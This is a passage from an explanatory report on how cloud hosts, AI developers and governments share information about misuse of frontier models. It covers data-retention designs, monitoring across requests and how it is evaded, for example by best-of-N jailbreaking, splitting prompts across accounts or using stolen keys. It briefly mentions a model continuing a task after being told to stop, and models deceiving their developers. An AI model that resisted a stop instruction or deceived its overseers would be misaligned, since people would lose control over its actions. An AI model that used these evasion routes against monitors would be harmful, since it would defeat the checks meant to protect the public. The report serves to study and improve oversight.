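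For Claude in Foundry, Microsoft says it "will" share customers' contact information and transaction details with Anthropic, and "may" share certain billing and usage information. The word "will" is unusually firm for this kind of document. The stated purpose is to let Anthropic contact customers about the model, and buying the model triggers the sharing, whether or not anyone suspects misuse. The information still helps an investigation, because if Anthropic catches a Foundry customer writing ransomware, it should already have a name and an email address, though both could be false.

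Microsoft doesn't promise to tell Anthropic when somebody steals a Foundry customer's login. Anthropic would see the thief's prompts and might recognize them as harmful, but Microsoft would have the evidence that the login was stolen.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Forum's executive director listed the same six members at a hearing in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026).

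The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak.
- Threats are attempts to access or manipulate a model without authorization. Members can share who may be behind them, how they work and technical indicators.
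- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

Amazon's Fable jailbreak belongs in the first group. Since Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, Amazon could have reported the jailbreak through it, though neither company has said that it did. The agreement would have helped less with the next step, when Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary, because a month earlier the Forum was still exploring how its members might share information with governments.

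A stolen key could count as a threat, because it gives the thief unauthorized access to a model. But the Forum says it designed the agreement narrowly, to manage major risks to national security and public safety such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Thieves who resell access to a sexual role-play chatbot meet the definition but have little to do with those risks. Members may therefore disagree about whether to share information about a routine theft under the agreement, even though the thief could later sell the same access to a much more dangerous customer.

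Three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members run big cloud platforms, but they belong to the Forum as developers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls the members the organizations "at the frontier of AI development" and says the agreement brings together the teams who build technical solutions to a defined set of risks. At Amazon, those teams may test models and never see a Bedrock customer's login records. The Forum hasn't said whether the teams that investigate cloud abuse take part. Several other companies that distribute models, including Oracle, Salesforce and Nvidia, are not members.

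Members may use the information they receive only for nine safety and security purposes. For example, if Microsoft tells OpenAI about a new jailbreak, OpenAI may use it to test its models, improve its safeguards or train a model to resist the attack. The list also includes profiling threat actors and improving systems that detect misuse. None of the nine purposes clearly covers banning a customer because of another member's tip, although an investigator who had profiled an attacker would presumably want to ban them.

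The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports good results but doesn't say how many warnings members have exchanged, how quickly they arrived or whether any came from a cloud platform. Its examples of what members have shared are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Members could have produced all of these by testing models, without monitoring customers. The Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

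The full agreement isn't public. One online commentator complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that this made it impossible to check whether or how the Forum would enforce it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, also found the details of the agreement's implementation unclear. The Forum has since published the list of permitted uses, but no deadlines or enforcement rules.

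### Cooperation against distillation

Developers have also used the Forum to protect their models from copying. Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum in April 2026 to detect distillation that broke their terms.

It makes sense for developers to share information about distillation, because a distiller who wants good training data may send the same prompts to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and pay for the accounts with the same cards. If OpenAI bans 50 accounts and shares the card details or network addresses, Anthropic can search its own records for them that afternoon. This example is hypothetical, since Bloomberg's report doesn't say which indicators the companies exchange.

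The published description of the Forum's agreement doesn't mention distillation. A competitor that copies Claude to save on research costs isn't obviously a threat to public safety, so the companies either take a broad view of what counts as a threat or cooperate partly under some other arrangement. Bloomberg lists Google, which runs a cloud platform, among the participants, but not Amazon or Microsoft. Their absence would matter because distillers also reach Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic has separately said it shares indicators of distillation with cloud providers, so Amazon may get them directly.

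### Tips between investigators

Much of the cooperation that outsiders know about has happened between threat-intelligence teams, the investigators who track particular attackers. Examples include OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the political posts in Kenya and Microsoft's work with OpenAI on the SesameOp malware. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it used the Forum for the Kenyan tip. The tip probably went directly from one team to the other, because fake grassroots posts about electricity prices don't fit well under an agreement about weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

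Before the Forum announced the agreement, it tried out briefings on its members' publications, including OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports and Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. But published reports usually come after the investigation, so these briefings are more likely to help a company find a second campaign than to stop the first.

An analyst with an informal contact at the other company can send a warning within minutes, without first deciding which of three categories it belongs to. But if either person changes jobs or is on holiday, the other may not know where to send the next warning, and the companies have published no rule that would help.

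### Promises to the government

In June, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and of "misuse patterns". The promise would therefore apply if Anthropic found a hundred accounts using Claude to attack hospitals, even if none of them had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic also said it would show the government its threat-intelligence reports before publishing them.

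Anthropic's promise is the only published arrangement here with both a trigger connected to misuse and some indication of speed, but both are vague. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and "quickly" could mean an hour or a week. The promise also covers only what Anthropic does. In June, Amazon took the finding to officials, and the promise includes no guidance on how a host should handle the next one.

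Anthropic also promised to take part in a clearinghouse, a central office for collecting and passing on reports, that the government set up under an executive order of June 2. Anthropic describes it as an interagency clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which suggests a focus on software flaws. If a model discovered a flaw in a popular web server, such an office could help get it repaired before criminals found it. A list of accounts that had misused the model might have to go elsewhere.

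Older promises mostly concern what a model can do, and the ones described here don't require developers to report customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, as of November 2025 Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information with governments if a model reached a dangerous capability threshold and posed a serious risk that the company hadn't reduced. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

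In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the government test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Officials can then find jailbreaks before customers do, but they can't observe misuse until people start using the model.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What is shared | Direction | How fast | Trigger | Duty or permission |
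|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Usage information without content | AWS to Anthropic | Not stated | None stated | Permission |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Account and usage information | Both ways | Not stated | None stated | Permission |
| Fable and Mythos on Google Cloud | Prompts and responses | Google to Anthropic | Not stated | Any use of the model | Condition of use for the customer |
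| OpenAI models on Azure | No content, other information not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Sharing content ruled out |
| Claude in Foundry | Contact details, transactions and usage | Microsoft to Anthropic | Not stated | Buying the model | Microsoft "will" share some, "may" share the rest |
| Frontier Model Forum | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Among six members | Not stated | None stated | Voluntary |
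| Cooperation on distillation | Information for detecting distillation | Among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Apparently voluntary |
| Anthropic's June promise | Significant jailbreaks and misuse patterns | Anthropic to US government | "Quickly" | A significant finding | Voluntary promise |

### No deadline for a host to warn a developer

None of these arrangements sets a deadline for a host to warn a developer, or lists events that should prompt one. AWS can suspend a Bedrock customer for breaking Anthropic's usage policy without telling Anthropic. The customer could then open an account on Anthropic's API the same day, and Anthropic would have no reason to examine it more closely than any other new account.

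The arrangements also don't require the developer to report back to the host. If AWS flags ten suspicious accounts to Anthropic and never hears what became of them, it can't learn which alerts were right, and its next ten will probably be no better. No published clause provides for one host to warn another, although a thief with stolen keys may well have some for both AWS and Azure.

Part of this gap is deliberate. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between *information sharing*, which is continuous and usually voluntary, and *incident reporting*, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. A host's early warning has features of both. It follows a specific event, but it goes to another company, often before anyone is sure that something serious has happened. The Forum thinks voluntary channels suit these early signals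 better, because companies that fear penalties will share less, and because broad reporting rules produce so many reports that the important ones get lost.

The concern about volume is justified. The hypothetical detector described earlier produced 10,089 alerts, of which 90 were real. If all the alerts came on the same day and a host had 24 hours from each one to warn the developer, checking them at half an hour each would take about 630 people working one eight-hour shift. The host would more likely send the whole list unchecked, including nearly 10,000 innocent customers.

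A host could avoid most of this by starting the reporting deadline later, when it suspends an account or confirms a theft, because somebody has already done the checking by then. In the earlier example, the host noticed the misuse on day 2 and the developer would have noticed on day 9. If the host took three days to confirm its suspicion and then had one day to report it, the warning would arrive by day 6, three days before the developer would have noticed. The first message could give only the model, the type of misuse and a few indicators, with details to follow. This would also make the deadline easier to meet, and the Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished investigation lead to unreliable reports.

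Such a rule would do nothing about misuse that the host never confirms. It could also tempt a host to delay suspending a customer, since the suspension would start the reporting period. But a host that wants to avoid reporting can already do so, because the present terms permit sharing but don't require it.

### What the companies may have agreed in private

The companies may have agreed to clauses that don't appear in their public documents. AWS would be unlikely to put a promise to Anthropic in its customer terms. A separate contract could already require AWS to report every suspended account to Anthropic within a day, and customers would have no way of knowing. According to Microsoft's support forum, the company's agreement with Anthropic may contain provisions that aren't public.

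Explicit denials are better evidence than silence. AWS says that it doesn't share retained prompts with developers, and Microsoft makes a similar promise about OpenAI. Customers could hold either company to its promise, so a private agreement to send the prompts anyway is unlikely. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that neither host routinely passes its customers' prompts to those developers, but much less safe to conclude that the companies have no deadline for reporting a stolen account.

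Companies also share more than their published arrangements require. Microsoft reportedly warned OpenAI in 2024 that large amounts of data were leaving through OpenAI's API, although Microsoft's customer terms don't describe such a warning. A developer might work well with a host's security team without a written deadline for sharing information. Another might have a strict deadline that nobody has ever had to use.

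The companies could clear up much of this without publishing their contracts. A host could say whether it must notify a developer after suspending an account for breaking that developer's policy, and within how many hours. It could also publish how many of these notices it sent in a year and how long they typically took. Customers and regulators would then see whether hosts share the information their terms allow them to share, and the numbers would be of little use to attackers.

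## Who stores and reviews customers' prompts

A cloud host can warn a developer about a prompt only if software flagged it during processing or someone kept a copy. In June 2026, copies of prompts sent to Claude Fable on Bedrock went to Anthropic, but since about September 1 they have stayed with AWS. OpenAI and Anthropic have also built systems in which the customer keeps the copies. These choices determine who learns of suspicious use and whether anyone can still read the prompts when a tip arrives.

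### Misuse that no single request reveals

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks a chatbot about a weakness in a company's software, and later asks in a separate conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might ask either question in the course of normal work, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time should probably let both through. Read together, the questions could be preparation for a break-in.

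The software can connect the two questions only if it still has the first when the second arrives. It could keep a short note instead of the full text, but then it would have to predict which harmless-looking questions will matter later.

In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, one of the examples in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt and hopes that one works. If the safeguards stop each variation 99% of the time, and the attempts are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 variations succeeds. If the attacker used a single account, a count of blocked requests would expose the attack, and nobody has to store prompts to keep that count. But an attacker with 300 accounts could send one variation from each. Only the similarity of the prompts would then link the accounts, and nobody can compare the prompts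 unless someone has stored them.

Anthropic says the same of espionage and data extortion, which its classifiers can detect only across many requests. For example, an extortionist might ask Claude to sort some files on Monday, estimate a company's cash reserves on Thursday and edit a demand letter the following week. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds the risk that the model itself might continue a long task after the user has told it to stop.

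Stored content also lets a company find past misuse. If a researcher reports a new jailbreak on the 20th of the month, a company that has kept the month's prompts can search them for anyone who already used it, instead of only watching for new attempts.

These are good reasons to expect storage to help, but they don't show how much. When announcing its system, neither company said how many attacks it had caught by comparing requests but would have missed by checking each one separately.

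### Checking each request and storing nothing

Under zero data retention, automated checks still run on every request, but the content is not kept afterward. Under Bedrock's strictest setting, "none", AWS writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage and sends none to the developer. Claude Opus 4.8 works this way even if the customer chooses a more permissive setting.

OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content left out of these logs, and those who get it become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies. The one exception is that if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review.

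A customer who asks plainly for ransomware may still be blocked at once, and OpenAI receives a signal identifying the type of activity. But nobody at OpenAI can go back and read what else the customer asked. Attackers know this, and in the case Anthropic found in May 2026, the operator whose users sought help making a virus more dangerous normally used zero data retention to hide their questions.

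### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all prompts and outputs for its most capable models be stored for 30 days, on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these "Covered Models" as models that are a substantial step up in capability and would create elevated risk if misused. The list now has six entries: Fable 5 and Mythos 5, their 5.1 versions (added August 31), and their 5.2 versions (added November 9).

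The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer apps and many business customers had never asked for zero data retention. It affected organizations that had asked for it, but they could limit the effect. For example, a hospital could keep zero retention in the workspace where doctors use Opus 4.8 and turn on storage in another where programmers use Fable. On Azure, the hospital would need a separate subscription.

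Anthropic says that none of its employees can read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged them. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the content after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

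Of the four designs, this one gives the developer the most information and control when the customer is the attacker. The alert goes to Anthropic, whose reviewers can read the flagged conversation and ban the account, and the customer can't delete the evidence. Anthropic can also compare prompts across customers, which it has to do to recognize distillation spread over hundreds of accounts.

When Fable 5 launched on Bedrock, AWS announced that Anthropic required 30 days' storage and human review of content. This conflicted with AWS's promise that model developers never see customers' prompts. Customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only with the retention setting "provider_data_share", which let AWS pass content to Anthropic.

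When a Fable classifier blocked a request and Opus 4.8 answered instead, AWS handled the answer under Opus's rules, so it neither kept the answer nor shared it with Anthropic. Anthropic would presumably have had the suspicious question but not the answer the customer received.

### What customers objected to

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in the Securosis critique that companies had used Bedrock because AWS was a neutral party between them and the model developers. Without that, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

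Part of the damage was contractual, because many companies have told their clients exactly which suppliers handle the clients' data. If Anthropic is added as a supplier, these companies have to amend contracts, update their records and recheck the legal basis for each use. InfoQ cited a Reddit user with health data who pointed out that US rules required a special contract with any company that received it. The user had such a contract with AWS, which was why they used Bedrock, but not with Anthropic. A German user called the change a "deal breaker" and expected many other European companies to agree.

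Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the stored prompts from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, a US law on data held by American companies. AWS is an American company too, so for a European bank that had used Bedrock with nothing stored, much of the new exposure came from the existence of a copy, whichever company held it.

Farris also complained about security. Anyone with a suitable Bedrock key could switch on sharing for a whole account with a single command, and AWS recorded the change under a different heading from most Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alarms might miss it. AWS published a way to block such changes, but Farris wrote that it wasn't available at launch.

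The retention setting could also help to catch thieves. If a company stores nothing, a thief with its key has to change the setting before using Fable. A change at 3 a.m. by an account that normally runs a chatbot is a good indicator of theft, and AWS can see it without reading any prompts.

In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular with customers and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same. But it still called storage essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. About a week later, its competitor OpenAI previewed a system that let customers keep zero data retention.

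Banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's willingness to lose sales is some evidence that it believed its own argument.

But at the start of September, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable as a stopgap until its replacement system was ready. That is hard to reconcile with the word "essential", unless Anthropic thinks storage is essential for customers it hasn't vetted and less so for a large bank that it has. Vetting helps against dishonest customers but not much against stolen keys, because thieves steal those from honest companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* itself gives stolen keys as a reason for monitoring.

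### AWS takes over the review

AWS stopped sending Fable content to Anthropic by about September 1, when it deleted the sharing clause from its terms. According to AWS's announcement of Fable 5.1, customers now choose a setting called "aws_review", and AWS keeps their prompts and outputs for its own staff to review.

AWS now applies the same rule to Fable 5.2. Anthropic still requires human review as a condition of access, but Amazon's employees conduct it.

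AWS says on its abuse detection page that traffic flagged by a classifier may go to human reviewers, but it says in its retention documentation that it may review content "on any request". A law firm deciding whether to put a client's contract into Fable would want to know which description is right.

The old "provider_data_share" setting still exists, but AWS now treats it like "aws_review", and customers who chose it in June don't have to change it. AWS says it does not share content with developers "today" and that nobody uses the permission the setting grants. A customer who objects to sharing should probably withdraw the permission anyway, as AWS recommends, in case the policy changes again.

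For Fable customers on Bedrock, AWS now has both the account records and the prompts. In the example of the accounting firm's stolen key, AWS could see the leak on GitHub, the strange login and what the thief asked Claude to do. No other company in the arrangement can combine all of that information. Anthropic received these prompts over the summer but no longer does, so it depends on AWS to tell it about a new jailbreak or a dangerous user.

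If the customer is the attacker, AWS's reviewers can read the flagged prompts and AWS can suspend the account. AWS usually emails the customer to ask for an explanation, which makes sense if the customer is a confused programmer but would alert an attacker that the activity had been noticed.

AWS could also compare prompts from different Bedrock customers, although it doesn't say whether it does. It can't compare them with Fable traffic on Google Cloud or Anthropic's own API.

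### Logs in the customer's own cloud

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which Anthropic announced in September 2026, move stored Claude prompts and outputs to the customer's own cloud storage. A bank, for example, can keep them in storage it already rents, such as Amazon S3, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems search a moving window of this traffic for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. When they find something, Anthropic alerts the bank, whose staff decide what to do.

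Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Many of them accepted monitoring, since they already watch their employees for theft and fraud, but objected to strangers reading the results. A law firm's privileged papers or a drug company's safety reports may be open only to people with the right training and clearance, which Anthropic's reviewers don't have.

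The customer can choose separately whether to use its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review, so a company could keep its own logs and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged conversations. EFS is free, but the cloud provider charges to store and move the data.

The larger cost may be staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says, "The alert queue is now yours to staff". If the system produced 20 alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, checking them would take ten hours a day, including weekends. A big bank has people for that, but a 40-person software company probably doesn't. If nobody there checks alerts over the weekend, a thief who starts on Friday evening might go unnoticed until Monday.

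OpenAI's equivalent is *Private Safety Processing* (PSP), which it previewed on August 19. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across conversations. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. Customers' programs can also fetch alerts directly through a command documented in OpenAI's published API reference.

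### Whether this still counts as zero retention

CX Today quoted Anthropic as saying that EFS offers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". The newsletter Popular AI (2026) had objected to the plan before the announcement, in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, arguing that where a compulsory copy is kept is a separate question from whether one has to exist.

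The objection is right that the stored copy creates a risk. Under EFS, a hacker who breaks into the bank in October might find September's prompts in a log, which couldn't happen under true zero retention. A court might also order the bank to produce them. Anthropic's claim is more accurate if "privacy" means privacy from Anthropic's employees, which is what most of the customers had asked for.

Both systems also rely on software that reads what the developer's staff can't. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discussed two ways to support this in a conference talk (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*). With *confidential computing*, a chip processes data in a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't look into. With *remote attestation*, the chip proves to an outsider which program is running there. A bank could check that the program reading its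 prompts is the one it approved and that the program reports only a category and a severity.

Tetali listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates could be especially awkward because when someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer wants to change its detection program the same day, but a careful bank wants to inspect the new version before letting it read anything.

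When OpenAI previewed PSP, the technical details weren't public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper and lists zero data retention with PSP among its options. Customers who choose this option must first set up their own storage.

### When the alert goes to the attacker

Suppose a company that sells "security testing" is really a front for a ransomware gang. Under EFS, Anthropic's software might detect that the company is developing an attack, but the alert would go to the gang. The gang would learn which requests look suspicious and could change its methods or delete the logs.

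Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it receives any part of the alert. It has other defenses, including classifiers that check requests as they arrive and don't depend on who stores the logs. Customers must also qualify for EFS, and a front company would find it harder to pass as a major bank than to open an ordinary account.

OpenAI gets slightly more information, because it learns the category and severity of each alert. If the front company triggers ten severe cyber alerts in a week, OpenAI can suspend it without reading its prompts. But real security testers might trigger the same alerts. OpenAI lets customers who appeal choose what evidence to share, and an honest tester would presumably share its prompts to get its account back. A gang would refuse or send edited ones. Refusing doesn't prove guilt, though, because a law firm might have promised its clients never to show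 their documents to anyone.

OpenAI can also take the stronger step of withdrawing zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models. Under "Private Retention", it then stores that customer's content in encrypted logs that its employees don't read unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which it may use when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, its employees may read the prompts that classifiers flag.

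OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing before it applies either measure. This is fair to an innocent customer, but a guilty one can use the warning to stop before the measure takes effect. OpenAI also can't recover prompts sent before the notice if nobody kept them.

A customer whose key has been stolen is very well placed to act on an alert. A bank, for example, can cancel a stolen key within minutes, and it knows better than Anthropic whether requests from Lisbon came from one of its own programmers. Much the same is true when an employee misuses the bank's account, as long as the alert doesn't go to that employee.

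Having customers keep their own logs therefore works best when the customer is the victim. It also leaves cloud providers with less to report. The bank may store its Fable logs with Amazon, but AWS can't read them if the bank encrypts them with keys that AWS can't use. If AWS noticed a suspicious login and warned Anthropic, Anthropic would still have to ask the bank what had happened.

### Patterns that no single customer can see

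A thief with keys from ten banks could send a tenth of an attack's requests through each. If the banks use EFS, the evidence is split among ten separate stores, each under its own set of keys. Each bank might get a weak alert or none at all.

Anthropic says that effective detection has to connect activity "across time and accounts". But one customer can have thousands of accounts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether EFS can compare content from different customers. OpenAI mentions attackers who "coordinate across accounts" and is equally unclear about this.

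The companies could detect some misuse across customers without pooling the prompts. Each customer's system could send the developer a short code calculated from each suspicious prompt, and the developer could look for matches. An exact code would miss the prompt if a single word changed. A code that tolerated small changes would catch more variations but would also reveal more about what the customer had written. Without any codes, OpenAI could still notice if ten banks had severe cyber alerts on the same afternoon, but it couldn't tell whether the same prompt had caused them.

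Products built on Claude add another company between the user and Anthropic. Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer, said in Anthropic's announcement that its customers' data and identities would never leave Cognition. Someone who misuses Claude through such a product may be anonymous to both Anthropic and the cloud provider. Only the product company could connect that person with earlier misuse, so it is an important commercial partner and Anthropic has to trust it.

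The four designs compare as follows:

| | Nothing stored | Developer stores | Host stores | Customer stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's API | Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | EFS, PSP |
| Who gets the alert | Whoever runs the check | Anthropic | AWS | The customer, with category and severity to OpenAI under PSP |
| Who can read content later | Nobody | A few Anthropic reviewers | AWS reviewers | The customer's staff |
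| If the customer is the attacker | Only single requests give it away | Anthropic can read the evidence and ban it | AWS can read the evidence and suspend it | It receives the alert about itself |
| Patterns across customers | Only in metadata and alert signals | Yes, in the traffic Anthropic stores | Possible within Bedrock | Not stated |

### Where Fable 5.2 content goes now

One company can buy the same model under several of these designs. The table shows what happens to Fable 5.2 content by default for a business customer without an exemption.

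| Route | Who stores it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google | Google and Anthropic, according to Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Google Cloud doesn't fully match any of the four designs. Anthropic says the stored data stays with Google, but according to Google Cloud's documentation on Advanced AI, the developer's automated tools also analyze it. If Anthropic's tools do this for Fable 5.2, the arrangement avoids some of the weaknesses of Bedrock's, because Anthropic knows the model best and can look for misuse itself. A customer who doesn't want Anthropic to have any access to its data would have a reason to choose Bedrock instead.

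Eligible customers can get an exemption from the default storage of their prompts. Anthropic introduced the exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 in September and has now extended it to 5.2, but only for a company's own internal applications. That excludes public chatbots, for example. Anthropic says it can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse.

On Bedrock, the exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 runs until December 31, 2026, after which AWS will again store all traffic for up to 30 days. The permanent replacement is starting to roll out. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Until an exempt customer starts doing so, nobody stores the content that Anthropic says it needs to find the most sophisticated attacks.

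### A tip on day 35

A security firm is investigating a break-in. On day 35 it finds that the intruder used Fable on day 1 to write the malware, and it tells Anthropic which account was responsible.

If the intruder used Anthropic's own API, Anthropic will have deleted the day-1 prompts around day 31, unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them. If a classifier flagged the malware on day 1, Anthropic still has the prompts but may already know about the account. The tip therefore matters most when the classifier missed the malware, but in that case Anthropic no longer has the prompts to review.

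Anthropic would still have any prompts sent since about day 5. If the intruder kept using the account, the recent conversations might show the same kind of work. Payment and account records may be kept longer than the prompts and could help identify other accounts. The security firm could also provide a copy of the malware, and Anthropic could search the past month's traffic from every customer for similar code.

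Under a design where nobody stored the content, even a tip on day 2 would have been too late to recover the prompts, as would one on day 35. On Bedrock, AWS would have deleted the prompts after 30 days at most, and it doesn't mention a longer period for flagged ones. A customer with its own storage could have kept everything for a year. If a thief had used that customer's key, the customer could have opened the day-1 logs and sent the relevant part to Anthropic. But if the customer was the intruder, it would probably have deleted the logs on day 2.

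Campaigns in Anthropic's published cases have lasted long enough for a 30-day retention window to matter. The criminals who used a stolen key did so for about three weeks. If someone had reported them on the last day, the record would still have been complete, and the first prompts would have been deleted about nine days later. In the month-long hacktivist campaign, the first prompts would have been expiring as the last ones arrived. Alibaba's distillation campaign ran from May to July, so no 30-day window could have held all of it.

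A 60-day window would have saved the day-1 prompts, but companies would have to store twice as much sensitive material, which hackers could steal and courts could order them to hand over. A less risky improvement would be to send part of the warning sooner. Suppose Microsoft notices on day 27 that someone may have stolen a Foundry customer's login on day 1, then takes eight days to confirm it and get its lawyers' approval. The warning reaches Anthropic on day 35, after the first prompts have been deleted. If Microsoft instead asked Anthropic on day 27 to keep that account's records for another month, the prompts would survive while Microsoft checked. Microsoft could make this request without accusing the customer of anything or revealing any content, and Anthropic could delete the records if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

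## What the law requires, permits and forbids a host to disclose

If Microsoft asks Anthropic to preserve the records of a Foundry account, it reveals something about one of its customers. Microsoft's lawyers therefore have to decide whether the law requires, permits or forbids the message, which depends mostly on what it contains and who receives it.

None of the US or EU laws discussed here requires a host to warn a developer that someone is misusing the developer's model. Existing reporting duties require disclosure to others, usually a government, and several apply only to developers.

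### What companies must report

| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law on child sexual abuse material | Online service providers, including hosts | Apparent abuse images they know about | National Center for Missing and Exploited Children | As soon as reasonably possible |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents involving their own models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
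| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents involving their own models | State government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Police or courts | Promptly |

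The child-protection law clearly binds hosts, but it doesn't require them to look for the material it covers. It applies to images, including realistic computer-generated ones, so the sexual role-play chats that Permiso found on hijacked Bedrock accounts would generally not be covered if they were only text. The National Center passes reports to the police, but the developer whose model made the images may never hear about the reports.

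SB 53 sets a high threshold for a critical safety incident. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries caused by the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Using a stolen key to run up a $1 million bill does not meet any of these criteria.

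SB 53 does not require AWS to report an incident involving Claude, though Amazon could have a duty to report incidents involving models it trains itself. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public, so AWS could report a Claude incident voluntarily. A tip from AWS to Anthropic could also start Anthropic's 15-day reporting period, which begins when Anthropic discovers the incident.

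The AI Act likewise puts the duty on the company that markets a model under its own name. AWS sells Claude as Anthropic's model, so Anthropic bears the duty. One rule in the act resembles an early-warning system. A business that uses a "high-risk" AI system, such as a hospital with software that ranks emergency patients, must report a serious incident immediately to the system's provider, and then to the authorities. But this rule does not apply yet, and it binds the hospital, not the cloud company. The provider may also be a small software firm that built the system on someone else's model, rather than the model's developer.

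If Bedrock counts as a hosting service, the Digital Services Act would require AWS to tell the police when its reviewers read a Fable customer's plan to poison a colleague. The act defines hosting as storing information at the customer's request, but AWS stores Fable prompts for its own abuse checks, so a lawyer could argue either way.

### Checking who the customer is

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have required a name, address, payment source, email address and phone number before a foreign customer could open an account. Cloud companies would also have had to record the network addresses used to manage the account, and keep these records for two years after it closed. A separate part would have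 made them report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks.

The department never finalized the proposal. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article by a CNAS contributor in the spring 2026 Issues in Science and Technology, said that cloud companies had no binding duty to verify customers or share that information with the government. It gave the example of Shenzhen University, which used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. The university's use of the chips became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

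Even if the rule had been finished, it would have done little about stolen keys, because the customer AWS verifies is the victim of the theft. The proposal defined the services it covered as those on which customers can run software they choose. Claude on Bedrock is a ready-made model, so it probably falls outside that definition, although the same AWS account usually gives access to rented servers that fall inside it.

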